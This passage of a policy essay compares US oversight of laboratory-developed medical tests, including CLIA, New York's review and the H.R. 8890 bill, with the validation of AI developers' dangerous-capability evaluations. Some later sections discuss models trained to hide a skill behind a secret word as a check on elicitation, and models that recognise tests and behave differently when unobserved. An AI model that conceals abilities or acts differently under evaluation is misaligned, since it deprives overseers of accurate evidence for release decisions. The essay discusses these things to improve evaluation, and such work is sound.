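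Some commentators doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. Conner (2026) therefore calls it "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The law firms that analysed the order are more cautious. Arnold & Porter notes in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that the order specifies no consequences for a developer that declines. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says officials might use the early access to win concessions. Such informal pressure could affect a release, but it would not give the government the FDA's legal power to refuse approval.

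The government has kept the details of the system secret, which makes it hard to judge how it works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finished the framework in August but had not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

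The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. In this respect, the government's benchmark is also an in-house test. The NSA has a good reason to keep its tasks secret, since they could help attackers, but developers give the same reason for withholding theirs.

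### How much of this validates developers' evaluations

| Check | What it examines | Closest equivalent in medicine | Does it validate the developer's evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK institute tests | The model | A second laboratory's test | Indirectly, if someone compares the results |
| Joint exercises | Evaluators' methods | Proficiency testing without known answers | No |
| Embedded assessments | The company's systems | Laboratory inspection | Rarely; METR tested some of Anthropic's monitors |
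| AILuminate | The model | A kit without FDA review | No |
| The network's guide | Nothing directly | Instructions for validation | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The model | Parts of premarket review | The developer must show validity |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the company's duties | Laboratory inspection | No |
| US executive order | The model's hacking ability | Voluntary premarket testing | No |

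Most of these checks examine the model or the company. Nobody appears to have counted all outside assessments by type, so the pattern could change if more confidential work became public. One of the exceptions is OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and retrain. Before releasing them, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst an attacker could do. It then had METR, SecureBio and another outside expert review the method, and it adopted about half of their recommendations. This resembles an FDA reviewer's examination of a manufacturer's study, except that OpenAI could ignore the advice.

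A rerun can also expose a fault in an evaluation, as SecureBio's harder version of its virology test did for o3. But if two testers use the same benchmark, their agreement is weak evidence that the benchmark is valid. Similarly, accurate readings of the KIF6 variant did not make that test useful.

Outside evaluators probably run new tests instead of reviewing the developer's because it is easier. Both require access to the model, but a review also requires the tasks, the harness, the scoring records and the results of failed attempts, most of which developers keep private.

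### Access and money

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant private access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. A developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Brundage and colleagues rank assessments on a four-level scale by how much the assessor takes on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where assessors rely heavily on information from the company. An assessor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

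Commercial evaluators often have business ties to companies they might assess. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* interviewed several about these problems. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, said she always works with the client to define a good result. This can make a test more relevant, because the client knows how it will use the system, but it also gives the client a say in the standard the system must meet. Shea Brown, who runs another evaluation company, said clients cannot tell which evaluators are competent.

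FrontierMath had a similar problem before anyone disputed o3's score. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI did not publicly disclose the funding until OpenAI announced its result. Epoch AI later called this lack of openness a mistake. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and would not have access to a separate set. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, and Epoch AI's willingness to publish a much lower score suggests that the funding did not determine its findings.

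In medicine, too, the organization under test normally pays. Laboratories pay the College of American Pathologists for proficiency testing, and kit makers pay fees to the FDA. But a laboratory that needs proficiency testing cannot negotiate which samples it receives or withhold a failing grade from its regulator. An AI developer can often choose its evaluator, limit the work and decline to invite it back. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites *AEF-1*, a list of minimum conditions for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. An evaluator can refuse work that does not meet such conditions, but the developer can then look for another that will accept it.

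## 2025 to 2026: proposals for checking in-house tests, applied to AI evaluations

After the March 2025 ruling, efforts to check in-house tests moved from the FDA to CMS, the agency that runs CLIA. The main options fall between full premarket review and self-validation, in which only the laboratory's director approves the evidence. New York State and Medicare already had intermediate arrangements of this kind. In May 2026 Neal Dunn, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced a bill that would apply their decisions nationwide.

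### New York's review by risk

The New York State Department of Health had received more than 15,000 applications for in-house tests by March 2020, according to its *CLEP Releases LDT Review Data*. Its review programme dates from 1991. A committee of specialists now assigns each test to a risk category. The department approves low-risk tests immediately, without a technical review. A laboratory can offer a moderate-risk test while reviewers examine the evidence, but it can't offer a high-risk test until they approve it.

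CLIA inspectors look at a laboratory's validation much later, during a routine visit every two years, as *FDA oversight of NSIGHT genomic research* explains. By then, patients may have been getting results for months. Kahles and colleagues note that, unlike New York's reviewers, CLIA inspectors do not review clinical validation. New York also requires proficiency testing for some substances that are not on the federal list, according to the state Department of Health's *CLEP PT Guide 2026* (2025).

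More than half of laboratories' applications to New York could not be approved as first submitted, which suggests a weakness in the moderate-risk category. If applications in that category have problems as often as the rest, patients receive results from many tests before the state finds the evidence for them inadequate.

### Medicare's MolDX

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses MolDX to help decide which molecular tests to pay for. According to Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA*, MolDX assesses a test's clinical validity and its clinical utility, meaning whether using the test improves patients' care. Clinical utility is harder to show, because a test may predict a disease correctly without changing how doctors treat the patient.

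MolDX cannot ban a test, so a laboratory that fails the assessment can still sell to patients who pay for the test themselves or whose insurers are less strict. But many people with cancer are over 65, so a laboratory that sells cancer tests usually needs Medicare to cover them.

A large customer could put similar pressure on an AI developer. For example, a government department might refuse to buy a model until the developer had documented how it validated its safety evaluations. This would need no new regulator, but the customer would mostly care about risks to itself, rather than risks to people outside the purchase, such as the owner of a network that someone else attacks with the model.

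### The Enhancing CLIA Act

Dunn's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (H.R. 8890), is the first on diagnostics regulation since the ruling, according to the law firm Covington. It would write the judge's conclusion into law, so that in-house tests would not be devices and CMS would oversee them. It would also add a duty that CLIA does not impose. Starting two years after enactment, a laboratory could not use an in-house test in patient care without "a reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity".

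The laboratory would meet the analytical part by establishing performance specifications, much as it does now. The clinical part would require documented evidence that the test achieves its stated purpose. The bill lists ten acceptable kinds of evidence, from clinical studies to published papers and case histories, and lets the health secretary accept others. One kind can be enough, so a laboratory could cite a favourable paper and leave out several unfavourable ones.

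The laboratory could start testing patients without any outside review of this evidence. It could ask an approved third party for a "supplemental affirmation" that the test meets the standard, and the reviewer would have 60 days to decide. The FDA would qualify automatically as a reviewer. Approval by New York or a favourable MolDX assessment would also count as an affirmation.

Covington lists the advantages of an affirmation. CMS could not challenge the test's validity for the purposes the affirmation covers. Medicare would treat the test like an FDA-approved one in national coverage decisions, and drug companies could use it to choose patients for a new drug. These incentives are strong for a laboratory with an expensive cancer test but weak for one with a cheap test that few insurers question.

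An affirmation would not expire unless the reviewer lost its own approval. A laboratory that failed to get one could try again with the same reviewer or another. The reviewer would have to tell the health secretary only in serious cases, such as false claims or probable serious harm, and only if the laboratory kept offering the test. If a poor test had a 30% chance of passing any one reviewer's check, and reviewers decided independently, a laboratory that tried three reviewers would have a 66% chance of getting an affirmation.

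CMS could order a laboratory to stop running a test that lacked an affirmation and did not meet the standard. It would first need credible information about a specific problem. The deadlines for questions, answers and corrections total up to 180 days, and the laboratory could keep testing patients during that time.

The bill would also create the national list of tests that the FDA never had. Laboratories would enter each test used in patient care, with its purpose, a summary of its performance and any approved kit that it modifies. For a new test without an affirmation, they would add a summary of the clinical evidence. They would have five days to report a death linked to a wrong result, and would have to report other serious harm every quarter. Kirby and Arnaout point out that laboratories already sell some tests, such as broad panels for bacteria in urine, without robust evidence that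 the results matter. Doctors could spot such tests more easily if they could read the entries. The American Society for Clinical Pathology's *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026) calls this database public, but the bill provides only that its website "may include" access to the entries.

Another clause requires the health secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest at organizations that provide several kinds of oversight. The rules would matter for the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which could apply to issue affirmations in addition to its existing services.

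The bill went to two House committees. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The CMS request and the replies

CMS can change the CLIA regulations without a new law. Many of the technical rules have barely changed since 1992, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). On July 16, 2026, CMS and the CDC asked the public what to update. Their questions included what difficulties laboratories have in establishing the performance of in-house tests, how laboratories modify test kits, and how laboratories check AI tools that interpret results.

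The Association for Molecular Pathology, which had sued to stop the FDA rule, urged CMS in its reply to explicitly require laboratories to establish the clinical validity of every in-house test (AMP, 2026). It argued that existing law already gives CMS the power to do this, and that molecular laboratories already establish clinical validity. Its list of acceptable evidence closely resembles the bill's and also includes case histories. The main disagreement is therefore now over who, if anyone, should check the evidence of clinical validity, rather than whether laboratories should have it.

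In *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026), CAP calls CLIA an adequate baseline and advises CMS not to expand it. Yet in an earlier letter, CAP opposed giving CMS sole power over in-house tests, arguing that CLIA does not regulate clinical validity and that CMS lacks the expertise to judge whether tests work. If CMS does lack that expertise, it would need many more specialists to enforce H.R. 8890.

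The pathologist Kaitlin Sundling wants CMS to close the gaps in the oversight of in-house tests and the government to restore CLIA's advisory committee, which the health department dissolved in 2025. Sundling warned in September that laboratory groups expected CMS to propose looser rules.

CMS proposed to drop the current requirement that scientists with doctorates hold an approved board certification to direct high-complexity laboratories. ADLM (2026), the society for laboratory medicine formerly called AACC, strongly opposed the change. The proposal matters for in-house tests because the director decides whether a new test is ready for patients. CMS would relax the qualifications for that job while keeping the director's judgement as the main safeguard.

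### CLIA as a model for hospital AI

In February 2025, a group of researchers proposed CLIA as a model for overseeing AI that hospitals use in patient care. They identified where CLIA's quality requirements overlap with those that clinical AI needs, and suggested changes to adapt the model to AI. They intended it to complement central regulation by making hospitals and their professionals responsible for an AI system's quality over time. They based the proposal on this comparison of requirements, not on a trial in hospitals.

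In their proposal, the AI system takes the place of the in-house test. Suppose a hospital installs software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under a scheme like CLIA, a qualified person would first test the software on records of the hospital's own past patients, whose outcomes staff already know. Staff would repeat the check after each update, and inspectors could read the records of these checks. The vendor would have to cooperate. CAP told CMS that laboratories cannot adequately validate an AI system if essential information about it is proprietary.

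A developer evaluating its own model is like a hospital running its own test on a specimen, except that the developer usually has no recorded outcome to compare the result with. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty within medicine. Researchers built one surgical risk calculator from the records of 1,414,006 patients and could compare each prediction with what had happened to the patient. But a language model answers a medical question with a paragraph, and there is no single correct paragraph to compare it with.

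### One AI evaluation under the bill's requirements

The developer in the earlier example had 100 practice targets for hacking and planned to release its model without extra safeguards if the model broke into fewer than 30. The model broke into 22. A law on AI evaluations that copied H.R. 8890 would not require a locked configuration, meaning a test set-up that stays fixed, but the table includes one because AI evaluations change easily.

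| Requirement | In H.R. 8890 | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Performance specifications | Compulsory | Repeat runs, error rates and the range of scores it can trust |
| Evidence for the stated purpose | Compulsory | Evidence that scores predict help to real amateurs |
| Locked configuration | Absent | Fixed targets, harness, number of attempts and threshold |
| Outside affirmation | Optional | A full record for an approved reviewer |
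| Database entry | Compulsory, but public access is not guaranteed | Purpose, performance and any public benchmark it modified |

The developer's performance specifications would have to include the precision of its score. If the 100 targets are a fair sample of similar ones, a score of 22 is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 31%, and the upper end is above the developer's own threshold. With 400 targets and the same 22% success rate, the range would be about 18% to 26%. The developer would also have to state the range of scores in which the evaluation can separate weak models from strong ones. The evaluation can no longer separate them once every new model breaks into 98 of the 100 targets.

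**Evidence for the stated purpose.** The purpose is to find out whether the model would materially help an amateur attack real networks. Good evidence might come from having some amateurs attack a realistic network with the model and others without it. If amateurs do much better with models that score 40 than with models that score 10, the score is evidence of how much a model would help. The developer could avoid this work by stating a narrower purpose, such as measuring success on practice targets. An AI law would therefore have to require the developer to name the decision that the score supports.

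The bill has a useful category for unproven tests. It would let a laboratory use a test in a clinical investigation before showing the test's clinical validity, if the laboratory labels it "For investigational use only". A developer could label a new AI evaluation the same way and publish the score, but could not rely on that score alone to release a model without safeguards.

**Locked configuration.** Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend fixing the full set-up of an "AI judge", a model that grades another system's answers, before anyone tests it. They cite an audit of software that writes up medical visits, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The hacking evaluation is similarly sensitive to its time limits and tools, so the developer should fix these in advance and treat any change as a new version that needs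 fresh validation. A fixed set-up may underestimate a dangerous model's abilities, so testers should also be free to go beyond it, as long as they report that result separately.

Under outside affirmation, a reviewer would examine the evaluation rather than each new model. This could make outside checking much faster, because a developer might be able to use an evaluation on several models after one 60-day review. The reviewer would need to see the targets, the harness and the failed attempts. An AI law should also require every rejection to be recorded, so that developers could not quietly try one reviewer after another.

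In a database entry, the developer could describe the evaluation's purpose, precision and supporting evidence without publishing the targets. It would also name any public benchmark it had altered, so that readers would know not to compare the scores directly. The bill's error reports would be harder to copy, because a laboratory may learn of a mistake from a patient's doctor, but a developer might not learn that its evaluation had missed a dangerous skill until someone used the skill or an outsider ran a better test.

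### The missing samples with known answers

Accuracy is the only performance specification the developer could not fully supply. A laboratory can add a known amount of virus to a sample and check whether its test detects the virus. In the hacking evaluation, the password confirms that the model succeeded, but a failure may come from the model or from the harness. The worst mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities is to mistake a harness fault for a lack of skill in the model.

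As a partial substitute, the developer could take a model that breaks into 60 targets and train it to fail unless the prompt contains a secret word. A separate team that doesn't know the word would then try to bring out as much of the hidden skill as possible. If the team got the model to break into only 25 targets, its methods would have missed more than half of what the model could do. Testing a panel of such models, with different skills hidden in different ways, would show what kinds of ability the evaluation tends to miss.

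The substitute is limited because a skill deliberately hidden through training may be easier or harder to recover than one that a poor harness fails to bring out. Also, a laboratory can dilute a strong sample to make weaker ones, but nobody can build a panel model that is more capable than the best existing model. The panel would be least informative about the next model, which the developer most needs to assess.

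Human volunteers could help check what the scores mean. If professional security testers do no better on the practice targets than first-year students, the evaluation probably measures the wrong thing. But models and people fail for different reasons, so a test that separates good hackers from poor ones may not separate good models from poor ones.

Researchers can already check AI judges using cases with known answers. For example, they can remove one fact from an accurate medical note and have the judge grade both versions. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that judges of eight designs were little better than chance at telling the two versions apart, although they detected added or altered facts well. In another evaluation, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. An overall agreement rate can hide such failures. If clinicians rate five of 100 notes unsafe,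 a judge that passes every note misses all five but still agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time.

A law could require this check now for any evaluation that uses an AI judge, but it could not yet require a full panel of models with known skills, because nobody maintains one. Laboratories without a proficiency scheme can exchange samples instead, as a director interviewed in *LDTs in Flux* recommended. AI developers are unlikely to send rivals their unreleased models, but they could run one another's evaluations on models that anyone can download. If their results disagreed sharply, they would at least know that something needed investigating.

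### Differences that limit the comparison

Affirming an evaluation would not remove the developer's stake in the result, and staff could still run a sound test half-heartedly. Medicine partly guards against commercial interests by setting procedures in advance, and developers could likewise commit to a threshold and a number of attempts before seeing any score. Abou Mrad and colleagues also want the people who assess a changed system to be independent of those who selected it, and not to know which version they are grading. This blinding works well for grading written answers but less well for hacking tests, where skilled testers would soon recognize a more capable model. Outsiders would still need to repeat some of the tests.

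Models can also learn from published tests, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, and keeping the tasks secret only partly solves this. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that even secret cases lose their independence once developers use the results to guide revisions, and that rotating the cases alone does not prevent this. A developer that retrains its model after every bad score can fit it to secret tasks without training on them. An AI law would need to limit repeat tests on the secret tasks or require developers to report every repeat test, and H.R. 8890 has no such rule.

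Models that recognize a test are a more serious problem. Laboratory staff may take special care with a proficiency sample, but the sample can't react to being tested. A language model can sometimes tell from artificial details that a task is a test, and may then behave differently. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model obeys its instructions when nobody seems to be checking, and less for tests of skill, where the model would have to fail on purpose. Developers can make tests more realistic, but they can compare the results with behaviour in ordinary use only after release. Laboratory regulation doesn't deal with this problem, so CLIA offers little guidance.

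Better rules could reduce the problem of speed. In autumn 2026, Anthropic replaced one of its models after 69 days. At that pace, a developer could release two more models during the 180 days that CMS might need to stop a faulty test. An affirmation that never expires would suit AI even less well, since an evaluation can become too easy within months. A laboratory reports readings only within the range where it has shown that its test works. Similarly, an affirmation could lapse automatically once models scored above the range that the developer had validated.

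The small number of leading AI developers makes review easier in some ways. Laboratories have tens of thousands of in-house tests, while a few AI companies might have perhaps a few dozen important safety evaluations each, which would be a manageable number to review. A leading AI company could also easily afford the kind of application the FDA had planned to require, which would have been a heavy financial burden for a hospital. But a proficiency programme for five developers could not reveal much about what is normal, and an outside reviewer with only five possible clients might hesitate to offend one. Public funding would reduce the second problem.

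The most important difference is that H.R. 8890 relies on an existing system, CLIA, for certificates, qualified directors, inspections and records. If a laboratory ignored the new standard, CMS could act against the certificate it needs to operate. AI developers have no equivalent certificate. Some rules now require outside audits or evaluations, but no general system makes a qualified person responsible for each evaluation and sends inspectors to check the records. Legislators who copied only the bill's optional affirmation would leave out the CLIA requirements, which already apply to every laboratory with an in-house test. They would do better to start with similar basic requirements for AI evaluations and add affirmation for those that support high-risk decisions.

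### Product or service?

The ruling depended on whether an in-house test is an object or a service. H.R. 8890 would draw the line according to who uses the test. The FDA could regulate a testing protocol as a product if a company commercially distributed it to laboratories the company did not own, while a protocol used only in the company's own laboratories would be a service. Publishing or patenting a protocol would not make it a product.

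This distinction is hard to apply to software. CMS suggested in a proposed payment rule that a business could use existing test results to generate new information about a patient without being a CLIA laboratory. ADLM objected that CMS had defined the limits of laboratory testing inaccurately. The bill would count such analysis as laboratory work if the data identified the patient. Arnold & Porter add that the FDA may regulate software as a device even when it is part of a laboratory service. The same formula could therefore be a service, a device or neither, depending on who ran it and how they described it.

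The line between a product and a service is an even worse guide to whether an AI evaluation needs checking. The 100 practice targets would count as part of a service while the developer used them itself and as a product if it sold them to a rival, but the sale would not make them more accurate. How widely an evaluation is distributed does affect which kind of check works best. One central review of a widely sold evaluation's design would help every buyer, since a fault in it can mislead them all. A fault in a private evaluation misleads fewer developers but is harder for outsiders to find, so an inspector would have to examine the evaluation where the developer uses it.

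The purpose of an evaluation is a good guide to how much checking it needs. H.R. 8890 would exempt research tests from its standard as long as nobody used the results to make decisions about individual patients. AI developers could likewise keep running many small tests without formal validation while they build a model. Stricter duties would apply once a developer cited a result as a reason to release a model or leave out a safeguard.
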